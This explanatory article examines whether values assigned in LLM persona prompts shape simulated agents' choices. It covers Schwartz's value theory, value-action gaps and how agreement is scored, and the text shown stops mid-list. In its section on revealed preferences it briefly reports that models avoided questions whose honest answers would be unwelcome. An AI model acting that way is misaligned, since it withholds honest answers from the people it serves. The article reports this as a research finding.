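# Do values written into an LLM persona prompt shape its decisions, and does measuring them change the result?

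## Values, persona prompts and what the question means

A persona prompt instructs a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) to answer as a particular person. Researchers in psychology, economics and computer science use these prompts to create simulated people, usually called agents, and test them with surveys, games and invented social situations. Part of the appeal is that a model can answer for thousands of people in an afternoon, which is cheaper than recruiting them. Many of these prompts describe the person's values, on the old and reasonable assumption that people's values help explain what they do. Whether this assumption holds for a language model is harder to test than it looks, because the researcher who measures the agent's values has usually also written them into the prompt.

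### An agent with ten dollars

Suppose a researcher gives a model a description of a person who values benevolence highly and power little. The model then has 10 dollars to divide with a stranger, and it gives away 5.

"Values" could refer to three things here. The researcher's description is the agent's *assigned value profile*. If the agent also fills in a questionnaire about what matters to it, its answers are its *self-reported values*. An observer can also infer the agent's *enacted values*, the values its choices reflect, from the 5 dollars. These can differ: an agent might rate helping others at the top of the scale and then keep 9 of the 10 dollars. This mismatch is called a *value-action gap*.

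A study can compare any two of assigned values, self-reported values and behaviour. Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, compared assigned with self-reported values. They told six models, including GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, to answer as a person with a stated priority, such as protecting the natural environment, and gave them a 57-item values questionnaire. Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026), in *Teaching Values to Machines*, also related the agents' questionnaire answers to their behaviour, which they measured with further questionnaires and a game about giving to charity. They used *value prompting*, which starts each task with a short description of the value the agent should hold. The version for power begins "Imagine that you are a person who greatly values power." Other studies omit the values questionnaire and compare the assigned profile directly with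 the agent's choice.

It matters which pair a study has compared. When an agent's questionnaire answers match its profile, the model has read a description and answered in keeping with it. That is useful to know, but it doesn't show what the agent will decide about the 10 dollars. The human case is simpler in one respect, because nobody writes a participant's values in advance, so a psychologist can only compare what people report with what they do.

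*Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses terms like "values" for systematic patterns in a model's responses and makes no claim about a psychological state behind them. That definition is enough for asking about the 10 dollars.

### Ten values in a circle

Rozen's and Yehudai's teams both used values from a theory by Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. Attitudes and norms, by contrast, usually concern a specific action, object or situation. The theory's ten basic values fall into four higher-order groups.

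| Value | Central goal | Higher-order group |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Personal success by social standards | Self-enhancement |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Between self-enhancement and openness |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Openness to change |
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Openness to change |
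| Universalism | The welfare of all people, and of nature | Self-transcendence |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is often in contact with | Self-transcendence |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | Conservation |
| Conformity | Restraint of acts that would upset others or break norms | Conservation |
| Security | Safety and stability of self, relationships and society | Conservation |

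The rows follow the order of the values around a circle, so security, at the bottom, is next to power, at the top. Neighbouring values share a motivation, and one act can often serve both. For example, a promotion brings both success and control over other people. Values on opposite sides conflict, as when someone tries to dominate people and look after their welfare at the same time. Schwartz reports evidence for this structure from samples in 67 nations. A later version of the theory divides the same circle into 19 narrower values, and Rozen and colleagues used that version.

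Because the values are arranged in a circle, researchers can predict a pattern of correlations instead of just one. If a behaviour correlates most strongly with benevolence and least with power, its correlations with the other eight values should fall steadily along both sides of the circle from benevolence to power. This ordering of ten correlations is much less likely to occur by chance than a single predicted correlation.

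The profile in the 10-dollar example makes sense under this theory, since benevolence and power belong to opposed groups. The choice is less clear, because Schwartz defines benevolence as concern for people one knows and meets often, and places concern for everybody else under universalism. A person with this profile could be devoted to family and friends and still consistently withhold most of the money from a stranger. An experimenter who scores that choice as a failure is using the everyday meaning of "benevolence" instead of Schwartz's.

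### Portraits, and a common scale

Schwartz and colleagues developed the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) to measure these priorities. Each item describes a person in a sentence or two, and respondents rate how much that person is like them on a six-point scale from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". The items describe goals and wishes without identifying values as the topic. The European Social Survey, a large cross-national survey, has included a 21-item version since 2002, and GESIS, a German social science institute, publishes its full wording. The benevolence items describe a person who wants to help those around them and a person who is loyal to their friends. The power items describe someone who wants to be rich and someone who wants others to do as they say. A respondent's score for a value is the mean of their ratings on its items, which researchers usually reverse so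 that 6 means high importance.

The indirect wording is probably less effective with a language model than with a person, because the questionnaire may well have been in the model's training text. Ye and colleagues warn that a model can then simply reproduce memorised patterns.

Raw scores have a further problem, which is that people use rating scales differently. Some call nearly everything important, while others stay in the middle or save the top of the scale for one or two things. Schwartz (2003), in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, considers it critical to correct for this. The simplest correction is to centre the scores on the respondent's own mean:

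*centred score for a value = mean rating of that value's items − mean rating of all the respondent's items*

Suppose a toy questionnaire has one item each for benevolence, security and power. Ana answers 6, 5 and 4, so her mean is 5 and her centred scores are +1, 0 and −1. Ben answers 4, 3 and 2, so his mean is 3 and his centred scores are the same as Ana's. Ana rates power as highly as Ben rates benevolence, so their raw scores would make them look like very different people, but after centring they have the same priorities. An agent that answers 6 to every item has a centred score of zero on all three.

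Schwartz wants relative scores because, in his theory, most acts serve some values at the expense of others, so the trade-off between them should guide the choice. Giving away 5 dollars means caring more about the stranger's gain than about one's own, and a high benevolence score alone does not establish that.

Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, argue that centring can discard real information, because a person's mean rating can reflect how far values guide that person at all. In data from 54,673 Europeans, benevolence correlated with having a sense of direction in life at 0.19 on raw scores and 0.04 on centred ones, while the mean rating correlated with it at 0.22. They also show that centring tends to shrink positive correlations and strengthen negative ones. GESIS recommends centred scores for comparing people and for correlating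 a value with some other variable, but raw scores for regressions with several values as predictors. Anyone comparing a simulated population with a human one therefore has to check that both sets of scores are raw or both are centred.

### How well values predict what people do

A correlation, written r, runs from −1 to 1, and squaring it gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. (Correlation is only one way of scoring agreement between values and actions, and it has blind spots.)

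*Value Priorities and Behavior* (Schwartz, 1996) describes an experiment that is the closest human counterpart to the 10-dollar choice. Ninety students rated 56 values and then chose one of three ways to split money with an anonymous partner from their own group. They could take 2.5 Israeli shekels and give 2, take 2.5 and give nothing, or take 3 and give 1. Only the first counted as cooperation. Cooperation correlated at 0.38 with benevolence and at −0.37 with power, and the other values fell roughly into the order that the circle predicts. Together, six values that Schwartz had chosen beforehand as relevant explained 28% of the variation in cooperation.

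Schwartz also split the students into four groups by whether they were above or below the median on benevolence and on power. Of those with high benevolence and low power, the profile in the running example, 87% cooperated, compared with between 35% and 43% in the other three groups. High benevolence had no visible effect on students who also scored high on power, who cooperated exactly as often as students low on both. With 14 people in each of those two groups, this is only weak evidence, but it fits the idea of trade-offs between values. Schwartz had chosen the game because it removes most of the situational pressure that normally outweighs a person's values, so these correlations are probably high for a single act.

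Outside the laboratory, the link between values and behaviour varies by value. In *Values and Behavior*, Bardi and Schwartz (2003) found that stimulation and tradition related strongly to the common behaviours that express them, power moderately, and benevolence only marginally. They suggest that social norms explain the difference. If nearly everyone helps a friend because others expect it, helping reveals little about how much a particular person values it. Their strongest correlations were above 0.62, according to *Do 'good values' lead to 'good' health-behaviours?*, and the links stayed strong when partners or peers rated the behaviour. Later tests with the 19-value version of Schwartz's theory gave mixed support. In *Values and behavior: Validating the refined value theory in Russia*, 18 of the 19 values correlated more strongly with the behaviour that researchers had matched to them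 in advance than with any other, compared with 11 in *Values and Behavior Among Minorities in Southwest China*.

Lee, Bardi and colleagues, in *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?*, write that studies usually find a weak to moderate relation between values and behavior. They propose that the relation is stronger among people who consider a value very important and weaker among the rest. If so, an agent whose prompt puts benevolence near the top of the scale should be compared with people who rate it similarly high, for whom the value may predict behavior better than the average suggests.

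Values that correlate only weakly with behaviour can still predict it better than other variables do. In Schwartz's account of the 2001 Italian election, universalism correlated at −0.28 with voting for the centre-right, while the correlations for income, education, age and gender were all below 0.08. Other correlations may overstate how well values predict behaviour, since much of this research relies on people's own accounts of what they do. People like to appear consistent, and *Explorations in Reported Moral Behaviors, Values, and Moral Emotions in Four Countries* points out that values track reported behaviour more closely than actual behaviour. The same concern applies when an agent's "behaviour" is measured with another questionnaire.

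A broad personality trait such as agreeableness typically correlates at only about 0.20 with any single act, which leaves 96% of the variation to other causes. A person's stated intention to perform that act predicts it much better, with an average correlation of about 0.47. Psychologists explain the difference by the *principle of compatibility*, which goes back to work by Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein in the 1970s. It holds that a measure predicts behaviour best when the two are equally specific. For a single act, the measure should refer to the same action, target, context and time. "I intend to give this stranger half of the 10 dollars" matches the choice in all four respects, while "Benevolence is important to me" matches it in almost none, because it covers years of conduct towards many people. On this one occasion, mood, habit, the size of the stake or a suspicion about the experimenter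 may matter more than the value.

The principle also works in the other direction, because a general measure correlates more strongly with a general record of behaviour than with a single kind of act. Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports*, asked 703 people how often they had done each of 209 everyday things over a year. Most correlations between a value and one kind of act were quite weak. When the researchers pooled acts into composites, the average rose to between 0.32 and 0.37, depending on the method, though they reversed the negative correlations before pooling, using the same data, which inflates the figure somewhat. In their account, a person who values benevolence is more sensitive to the cues that call for it, but does not act benevolently on every occasion.

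A researcher can predict the agent's decision better either by watching it divide money in fifty different situations and adding up the results, or by asking it beforehand what it intends to do in this one. Asking takes less work, but it is very close to having the agent make the decision, and it may change what the agent then does.

### Three questions inside one

Whether values in a persona prompt shape an agent's decisions is really three questions, and the 5 dollars cannot answer any of them alone.

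One question is whether the profile changes the choice at all. Language models have *default preferences*, the choices they make when no one has assigned them a persona, and a model that splits money evenly by default would have given 5 dollars anyway. Researchers can test this by running the same choice with the profile, without it, and with the opposite profile. Most findings on people are correlational because researchers can't assign values to them. Simulations have an advantage here, since researchers can assign profiles to agents at random and measure their effects.

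A value profile may change an agent's choices in a way that values don't change people's, which is what matters if the agents are meant to stand in for people. People's values only loosely predict their actions. In Schwartz's experiment, 13% of the students with the profile most favourable to cooperation did not cooperate, and 35% of those with the least favourable one did. If every benevolent agent gives 5 dollars and every power-seeking agent gives nothing, the profile has a large effect, but the simulation misrepresents both groups. A tighter link between values and actions than people show is called *over-determination*, and it counts against the simulation just as a missing link does.

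The measurement may also produce the agreement it reports. The *decision input* is everything in the model's context when it makes the choice. In the running example, it includes a sentence about valuing benevolence followed by an opportunity to be benevolent, so a model that merely continues the text in the obvious way will pass. If the researcher gives the questionnaire first, in the same conversation, the input also includes the agent's own ratings, and the agent can make its choice match them. Schwartz's students also filled in a values survey before they played, and it may have influenced some of them. But the experimenter had not written their values, and they did not have their answers in front of them when they divided the money.

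## How agreement between values and actions is scored

Suppose there are now ten agents, and each can either share the 10 dollars or keep them. Five have an assigned value profile that puts benevolence first, and five have one that puts power first. A researcher who expects benevolent agents to share and power agents to keep can count how often this prediction holds:

*match rate = decisions that fit the profile ÷ all decisions*

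If all ten agents share, the match rate is 50%, because the prediction holds for the five benevolent agents and fails for the other five. If eight agents are benevolent and two are power agents, and all ten still share, the match rate rises to 80%. The profiles don't affect any agent's choice in either case, so the higher score comes entirely from the mix of agents.

To find the effect of the profile, the researcher has to compare the two groups. One way is to subtract one group's sharing rate from the other's. Another is *phi*, the correlation between two yes-or-no variables. If *a* benevolent agents share and *b* keep, while *c* power agents share and *d* keep, then

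*phi = (ad − bc) ÷ √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))*

| Ten agents | Match rate | Difference in sharing rates | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 benevolent, 5 power, all share | 50% | 0 points | undefined |
| 8 benevolent, 2 power, all share | 80% | 0 points | undefined |
| 5 and 5, choices follow the profile exactly | 100% | 100 points | 1 |
| 5 and 5, 3 benevolent and 2 power agents share | 60% | 20 points | 0.2 |

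Phi is undefined in the first two rows because the choices there don't vary, and a correlation requires variation. Cohen's kappa, a match rate corrected for chance, can still be calculated. It subtracts the match rate expected by chance from the observed rate, then divides the difference by its largest possible value. In the second row, the match rate expected by chance is 80%, the same as the observed rate, so kappa is zero.

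Of the agents that respond to their profiles at all, those in the last row look the least obedient, but they may be closer to people, since 0.2 is also the usual correlation between a broad trait and a single act. But the right benchmark depends on who is being compared, and these ten agents have opposite profiles with nobody in between, which makes a correlation larger. In Schwartz's experiment, students with opposite profiles had cooperation rates of 87% and 35%, which gives a phi of about 0.53 if the two groups were the same size. By that standard, 0.2 would be too weak for agents with such extreme profiles, and 1 would be far too strong. Ten agents are also too few to tell, because dealing out five "share" decisions at random would give the benevolent agents three or more of them half the time.

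Computer scientists often report F1 instead of a match rate. It requires them to call one outcome "positive":

*F1 = 2TP ÷ (2TP + FP + FN)*

TP is the number of cases in which profile and choice are both positive, and FP and FN count the two kinds of mismatch. The formula leaves out cases in which both are negative, so the score can depend heavily on which outcome is labeled positive. For the eight benevolent and two power agents who all share, F1 is 0.89 if sharing is labeled positive and 0 if keeping is.

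### Rankings, correlations and explained variance

With many decisions from one agent, a researcher can rank the values those decisions favour and compare the result with the ranking in the profile. The usual statistic is Spearman's rank correlation:

*ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1))*

Here *n* is the number of values and *d* is the difference between a value's two ranks. An agent whose profile ranks benevolence, universalism, achievement and power in that order, but whose choices swap the first two, has a ρ of 0.8. This score alone does not show that the profile shaped the choices, because a model whose default preferences already favour helping over power would produce the same ranking with any profile, or with none. This can be checked by scoring the agent's choices against other agents' profiles. If those profiles fit as well as the agent's own, its profile had no effect on its choices.

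Psychologists usually correlate one value with one behaviour across people, so a correlation across agents is the easiest figure to compare with theirs. It shows whether agents with higher benevolence scores give more, but not whether they give the right amount, because adding 2 dollars to every gift would leave the correlation unchanged.

Researchers can also ask how much of the variation in choices the whole profile explains:

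*R² = 1 − unexplained variation ÷ total variation*

When a profile has a single yes-or-no detail, R² equals phi squared, so it is 100% in the third row of the table and 4% in the fourth. R² does not show whether agents acted with or against their values. If every benevolent agent kept the money and every power agent shared it, the match rate would be zero and R² would still be 100%. A profile with many details can also fit a small sample by chance, so careful studies fit the prediction on some agents and test it on others.

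When agents vary less than people do, the score depends on whose total variance the formula uses. Suppose people's gifts have a variance of 4 and agents' gifts have a variance of 1, of which the profile accounts for 0.8. The profile then explains 80% of the agents' variance, but that amount is only 20% of the human variance. *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) reports both versions for synthetic survey respondents. The ranking of its two models reverses between the versions, but both models exceed the human figure in each.

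The broadest comparison uses every value and every behaviour at once. Yehudai and colleagues build a table of correlations, with ten values as rows and a set of behaviours as columns, for people and again for simulated agents. They then flatten each table into one long list and correlate the lists:

*similarity = correlation(human value–behaviour correlations, model value–behaviour correlations)*

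A high score means that the values most strongly linked to a behaviour in people are also most strongly linked to it in the agents, which the researchers found for most of their models. The score does not measure whether the correlations are the same size. If four human correlations are 0.3, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.3 and the model's are 0.9, 0.3, −0.3 and −0.9, the similarity is a perfect 1, although each of the model's correlations is three times too large. Reporting the slope between the two lists, which is 3 here, would reveal this. The correlations are also not independent, because neighbouring values in Schwartz's circle relate to behaviour in similar ways. A significance test that counts each correlation as a separate observation therefore overstates the evidence for a match.

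### What counts as an action

All these statistics take the agent's action as given, but no real money is transferred in a simulation. The tasks given to the model vary widely between studies.

In the least demanding test, the model rates an action that someone else takes. For *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025) took 206 questions from the World Values Survey and had GPT-4-turbo write everyday situations in which people with opposite answers would act differently. In one, a man or woman's spouse suggests that their elderly parents move in, and the man or woman either prepares a room or proposes a nearby care home. The tested models rated both actions, and in most cases their ratings correlated only weakly (0.1 to 0.3) with the values they had expressed on the survey questions.

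Part of this weakness may be noise. The researchers measured each model's survey answer in three ways: from the probability of the answer's letter, from the probability of the full answer, and from repeated samples of generated text. With all three methods, answers often changed when the researchers reworded the instructions or reversed the options, especially in smaller models. Counting changed answers even misses some of the instability, since a model that moves from 60% to 90% in favour of an option still gives the same final answer. Noise of this kind lowers any correlation:

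*observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of values × reliability of actions)*

If half the variation in each measure is noise, a true correlation of 0.6 appears as 0.3.

A more common design has the model pick an option in an invented situation. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, wrote 23 general questions and several concrete versions of each. They ask, for instance, whether it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and then whether an autonomous car should swerve into two people to avoid five. If *p* is how often the model favours a principle in general and *q* is how often it favours it in the concrete cases, their two measures of the gap are

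*absolute deviation = |q − p|*

*KL divergence = q ln(q ÷ p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q) ÷ (1 − p))*

KL divergence weights a departure from a near-certain answer more heavily than an equal departure from a less certain one. A fall from 0.9 to 0.5 and a fall from 0.7 to 0.3 both have an absolute deviation of 0.4, but their divergences are 0.51 and 0.34. The choice of measure therefore affects how models compare. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash had nearly the same average deviation, 0.37 and 0.36, but their average divergences were 0.70 and 0.42.

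Some of the pairs also compare different things. In one pair, the general question is whether people put looks before money when they choose a partner, and the concrete question is which of two women "Peter" likes. Someone could consistently believe that most people put looks first and still prefer the richer woman.

An agent can also write dialogue, such as a reply to a stranger who asks for half the money. This gives it more freedom than choosing between two options, but a rater, usually a second language model or a human coder, then has to identify which values the reply expresses. The score therefore depends partly on the rater's own idea of how a benevolent person talks.

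In economics, people's choices count as revealed preferences only if they face the consequences. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, argue that Gu's concrete cases fail this test because they are still hypothetical. In their own experiments, 20 models chose between two tasks and then had to start on the one they picked. The choices included converting 80 temperatures or 160, answering one of two questions, and doing one of two pieces of professional work. When output lengths were matched across tedious and creative tasks, models usually chose the shorter version more often for the tedious ones. They also avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome.

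Wang and colleagues turn such choices into a ranking with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each option a strength *s*. The probability of choosing one option over another depends on the difference between their strengths:

*P(A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B + position bias))*

The last term is needed because several models strongly favoured either the first or the second option listed. The researchers also measured coherence by the probability that three options form a loop in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. More capable models had fewer loops. It is debatable whether doing a dull task is a sacrifice for a model in the way that losing money is for a person. Still, a model cannot show agreement just by picking the admirable option, because the design requires it to carry out its choice.

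*Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests models in 394 working software environments, where they use tools to complete 4,335 tasks. Each task contains a conflict between two values that the instructions do not mention. For each task, psychologists checked two example action sequences, one favouring each value, and a list of behaviours that distinguish them. A judge model scores the agent from 0 to 2 on each behaviour, and the adherence score for a value is the weighted sum of these scores divided by the maximum possible. An agent can therefore score high on both values or on neither. A separate Bradley–Terry ranking records which of the two it favoured.

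The same model could show quite different values when it answered multiple-choice questions than when it acted in these environments. The values it showed also depended on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step. Among Schwartz's ten values, conformity ranked seventh for Claude Sonnet 4.6 under a basic harness and second under another called OpenClaw.

Dong and colleagues also tried to make models rank five moral values in a new order. A prompt put an average of 1.3 values in the intended place, barely more than the one expected from a random order. Instructions built into the harness as a "skill" put 3.7 in the intended place, although that figure uses the best of three harnesses for each model. A profile that works in a questionnaire may therefore have very little effect when an agent is using tools to do a job.

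### Stated values against chosen actions

*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025), which brought the term "value-action gap" to language models, uses the second kind of action, picking an option. The study combined 12 countries with 11 topics, such as health, work and religion, to make 132 situations. It then paired each situation with each of 56 values from Schwartz's earlier survey, along with a short definition of the value. For every combination, a language model wrote one first-person action that expresses the value and one that rejects it, for a total of 14,784 actions in 7,392 pairs.

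The researchers then gave seven models two tasks in separate prompts. Each task had eight wordings, and they averaged the results. In the first task, the model is told to imagine coming from a certain country and rates how strongly it agrees with a value in the context of a topic. Half the wordings request this rating directly, and half describe a person and have the model rate how similar it is to that person. In the second task, the model sees the two actions in shuffled order and chooses one. The prompts name a country but assign no values, so the study compares the values models report with the values they act on. It does not test whether an assigned profile would work.

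In one example about work in India, a model disagreed with "social power", which the survey defines as control over others and dominance, but then chose to make decisions for a team, delegate tasks and hold everyone to a timetable. In another, about religion in the United States, a model agreed with loyalty but chose to criticise members of its religious group in public when it disagreed with them.

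Shen and colleagues use three measures of the gap. For the first, they reduce both responses to agree or disagree and calculate F1. The second is the distance between the two responses before that reduction:

*distance = |stated score − action score|*

Scores run from 0 for agree to 1 for disagree. A stated score of 0.45 and an action score of 0.55 count as a mismatch, while scores of 0.05 and 0.45 count as a match, even though they are four times as far apart. The third measure ranks the 56 values by distance within each situation. This shows where a model is least consistent, but some value always ranks first, even if all the distances are tiny.

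Overall F1 scores ranged from 0.18 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini, and the researchers conclude that models' stated values align poorly with their actions. The misalignment looks much milder in their count of mismatches, where the models contradicted themselves in only 14% to 19% of the 7,392 pairs.

The difference comes from the scoring. The researchers treat "disagree" as the positive outcome, so the many cases in which a model agrees with a value and acts on it don't count towards F1. The paper acknowledges this imbalance and estimates that random guessing would score about 0.3. If "agree" were the positive outcome, GPT-3.5-turbo would score about 0.89 and GPT-4o-mini about 0.91, which removes most of the difference between them. These two figures are worked out from the published F1 scores and mismatch counts, and they are rough because the published scores are averages.

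A high match rate isn't conclusive either, as the example of the agents who all share shows. In 1,385 of GPT-3.5-turbo's 1,421 mismatches, it rejected a value and then chose the action expressing it. It seems to have picked the value-expressing action almost regardless of what it had said. Claude Sonnet 4 mostly did the opposite. In 903 of its 1,106 mismatches, it endorsed a value and then didn't choose the action expressing it. The low F1 scores do reflect that models often act on values they have rejected, but they are a poor summary of how often models contradict themselves.

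GPT-4o-mini's F1 ranged from 0.67 for the United States to 0.47 for the Philippines, and several models scored lower for African and Asian countries than for Western ones. Some of this variation could again reflect how often a model disagrees with values in each country. Measured by distance, most of GPT-4o-mini's gaps between values and actions were small, but those for "independent", "choosing own goals" and "moderate" were larger. The gap for "choosing own goals" was the largest of all for the Philippines but small for the United States.

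In another test, GPT-4o-mini read actions from two other models and predicted whether the model had agreed with the value. Its F1 was about 0.8 from the action alone and up to 0.83 with an explanation added. This gain is surprisingly small, because the explanations in the dataset explicitly state whether the action supports the value. The researchers coded agreement as "true" in this test, which may be one reason these scores are so much higher than those in the main results.

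### Whether the actions express the values

Someone can refuse to dominate people and still run a team on schedule, so the Indian example may not show a gap between value and action. Shen and colleagues did check the actions used in the test. Two AI experts chose the best of eight prompts for writing them, and 27 people from nine of the countries assessed a sample of 90. By majority vote, 88% of the sample correctly reflected agreement or disagreement with the value. The remaining 12% is close to the models' mismatch rates, so faulty items could account for a fair share of the mismatches.

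This check also relies on what readers think an action expresses. In *Value Portrait*, Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) use a stricter test by checking whether people who hold a value more strongly also endorse the response more. They collected 104 questions that people had put to chatbots, an online forum or an advice column, and had GPT-4o write five different answers to each. About 46 people rated each answer for similarity to their own thoughts and filled in the 21-item Portrait Values Questionnaire. An answer counts as a benevolence item, for example, only if its ratings correlate at 0.3 or more with the raters' own benevolence scores.

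Few labels from older datasets passed this test. In the samples Han and colleagues checked, only 5% of items from the ValueNet dataset and 10% from FULCRA matched their labels. When the researchers asked GPT-4o for answers that expressed a particular value, only 11.25% of the answers were related to it. Text that an annotator labels as benevolent, or that a language model writes to express benevolence, often doesn't appeal to benevolent people in particular.

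Values and actions usually correlate at about 0.2, however, so many acts that do express a value would miss the 0.3 threshold. Other items will pass by chance. With 46 raters, about 4% of unrelated pairs would reach a correlation of 0.3 in either direction, which is a little over 200 of the 5,200 pairs of answers and values. The researchers found 549 pairs that reached it. Rating an answer as similar to one's own thoughts is still only endorsement, the least demanding kind of action.

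Responses from the 44 tested models were consistent within each value. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely items with the same label vary together, was between 0.76 and 0.96. This supports treating each value's items as a scale, but it doesn't confirm that the scale measures the value it is named after. When the researchers prompted GPT-4o to value benevolence, its benevolence score rose by 0.11 and its security score by 1.08. They conclude that GPT-4o lacks a deep understanding of benevolence. However, its benevolence score may have had little room to rise, since most models already scored high on that value, or the benevolence items may not separate benevolence from security well.

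Most of the 44 models put benevolence among their top values. In the working environments of Dong and colleagues, benevolence was near the bottom for 14 mostly newer models. The comparison is loose because both the models and the tests differ, but a researcher who saw only one of these results would describe language models' default preferences very differently from one who saw only the other.

### How the proxy changes the gap

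A study of people shows how much can depend on the way researchers measure an action. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, used a public dataset called PRISM, in which 1,396 people said how much seven qualities of a chatbot's answers mattered to them, such as being factual, safe or creative. The same people then rated 29,347 answers from 21 models. If stated priorities guide ratings, people who care more about a quality should reward it more:

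*weight a person gives a quality = average weight + γ × that person's stated priority*

A γ of zero means that the stated priority makes no difference. To estimate γ, the researchers used three measures of how much of each quality an answer had. The first was a text feature chosen to match the survey's wording, such as the density of numbers and names for factual content. The second combined 12 text features, weighted by how well they predicted what people perceived. The third was the rating that other participants had given, for that quality, to the model that wrote the answer.

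| Measure of the quality | Average γ |
|---|---|
| One matching text feature | 0.00 |
| Twelve features, weighted by perception | 0.33 |
| The model's reputation among other participants | 0.85 |

With only the first measure, the researchers would have concluded that people's stated priorities have no bearing on what they reward. The third measure shows a clear link for the same people and ratings. This link was also specific, because it disappeared when the researchers matched each priority with the model's reputation for a different quality. Most of the text features were poor stand-ins. For example, the density of numbers and names was almost unrelated to how factual people found an answer, although they did find longer answers more factual.

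Better matching may not be the only reason for the stronger link. A reputation averages many people's judgements, so it contains less noise than a feature of one answer, and that would strengthen the link even without better matching. After correction for multiple comparisons, the middle measure did not differ reliably from either of the others.

Specific statements predicted a specific behaviour better than general priorities did, as the principle of compatibility would suggest. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings, but their relative priorities among the seven qualities did not predict this. The result held even though the rules for detecting such requests were crude and found only about a fifth of those a human coder identified. That low detection rate is a reason for caution when inferring values from dialogue.

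Even a real link between people's values and their choices can be useless for predicting what one person will choose. A general model that ignored individual differences ordered pairs of answers correctly 65.8% of the time, and adding people's stated priorities did not detectably improve it. The best personal information added 0.13 percentage points, compared with 1.11 for a better general model. People did differ in stable ways, but most had only about six conversations, and estimates of a person's weights from one half of those conversations correlated at 0.02 with estimates from the other half. Simulations by Chen and colleagues gave similarly low figures even when the simulated data included real differences between people.

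A researcher can easily have simulated agents make hundreds of choices and average out much of this noise. But more choices don't help if the action is a poor proxy for the value. Giving money to strangers, for example, may be a poor proxy for benevolence.

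## What a value description in the prompt changes

A value profile must at least change the agent's answers, and value prompting is the simplest way to test whether it does.

Yehudai and colleagues name the value in the first sentence of each description and define it in Schwartz's terms in the second. For benevolence, the second sentence also lists traits such as being honest and loyal. When the researchers kept only the name of the value, the models still responded, but their answers fitted Schwartz's circle less well.

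The task comes directly after the description. In the charity game, the model has 15 Israeli shekels, about $3.50, which it can keep or contribute. If it contributes, an anonymous partner receives 15 shekels and a social cause of the model's choice receives another 15. The model rates how likely it is to contribute, from 1 to 7, then makes a final decision. The researchers run each prompt 100 times, with a setting that lets answers vary between runs, and treat the results like those of human participants.

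Early models responded poorly to this kind of prompt. In *From Values to Opinions*, Kang, Park and colleagues (2023) listed ten value scores in the prompt of LLaMA-7B, a small model, and gave it a values questionnaire. Its answers typically missed the assigned scores by about 2 points on a six-point scale, and ChatGPT did only slightly better. Training a separate copy of LLaMA on each of 128 value profiles from European survey data reduced the error to about 0.9 points. The trained copies also predicted Europeans' opinions better than the prompted models did. The test of behaviour is less convincing because it compared the models' answers with the assigned profiles, not with what people had done, and because it used items from ValueNet, whose labels mostly failed the later check by Han and colleagues.

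### Steering a questionnaire

Newer models follow a value description without extra training. In *Exploring the Manifestation of Schwartz's Basic Human Values in Large Language Models*, Hyland, Newsham and Prince gave GPT-4o-mini a persona for each of the ten values, described with three trait words, such as freedom, creativity and independence for self-direction. They also wrote a reverse persona for each value, using words with the opposite meaning, and added a "neutral individual" for comparison. Each of the 21 personas filled in a 57-item values questionnaire 300 times. On all 17 scales the researchers compared, the persona that favoured a value scored above the neutral one, and the reverse persona scored below it.

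The researchers report these differences as t-statistics, which grow with the number of runs. They can be converted into standard deviations:

*shift = t × √(2 ÷ 300)*

For the personas that favour a value, the shifts range from 1.6 standard deviations to nearly 13, with the largest for tradition. These standard deviations measure how much one model's answers vary between runs. In a human sample, where they would measure how much people differ from one another, shifts of this size would be implausibly large.

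The prompt also changed answers about values it did not name. This is better evidence of an effect than a model told to value tradition agreeing that tradition is important, which is to be expected. Personas that rejected self-direction or stimulation answered much like those that favoured conformity, tradition or security. Rejecting benevolence or universalism produced a profile close to that of valuing power. Schwartz's theory predicts both results because these values lie on opposite sides of its circle of values. Three trait words were therefore enough to shift the whole profile.

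Security was the exception. The persona that rejected security still scored above the median human on personal security, and the persona that favoured it scored below the median human on the security of society. These scores are centred, so they measure the priority of security relative to other values.

Details unrelated to values also affected the results. Feminine wording of the items changed 8 of the 19 narrower value scores, and masculine wording changed 5. The layout of the questionnaire mattered even more. When all 57 items appeared in one prompt, answers to items on the same value varied together acceptably for 16 of the 19 values. When each item had its own prompt, they did so for none. This is expected, because the model got the same generic prompt each time and its separate answers were independent draws. A person brings the same values to every item, whereas a model answering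 in separate conversations has only what is in the prompt to connect its answers.

### From values to reported conduct

In their main experiments, Yehudai and colleagues tested seven models, from Flan-T5-XXL, released in 2022, to the much larger Qwen3-235B, using ten descriptions, each of a single value. The models answered the values questionnaire and the behaviour tasks independently, so an agent's answers on values could be related to its answers on behaviour only through the description that came before both.

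The first test used yes-or-no statements about politics, religion, ethics and personality, 50 for each trait or view. Models agreed more with politically conservative statements when the prompt described conservation or self-enhancement values than when it described openness or self-transcendence values. The same pattern is found in people. The descriptions do not mention party politics, although the one for universalism includes social justice and the one for security includes national security.

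To compare the models with human samples, the researchers had to combine ten single-minded types into a population. Up to 53% of people have no single dominant value, and the researchers tried several ways of handling them:

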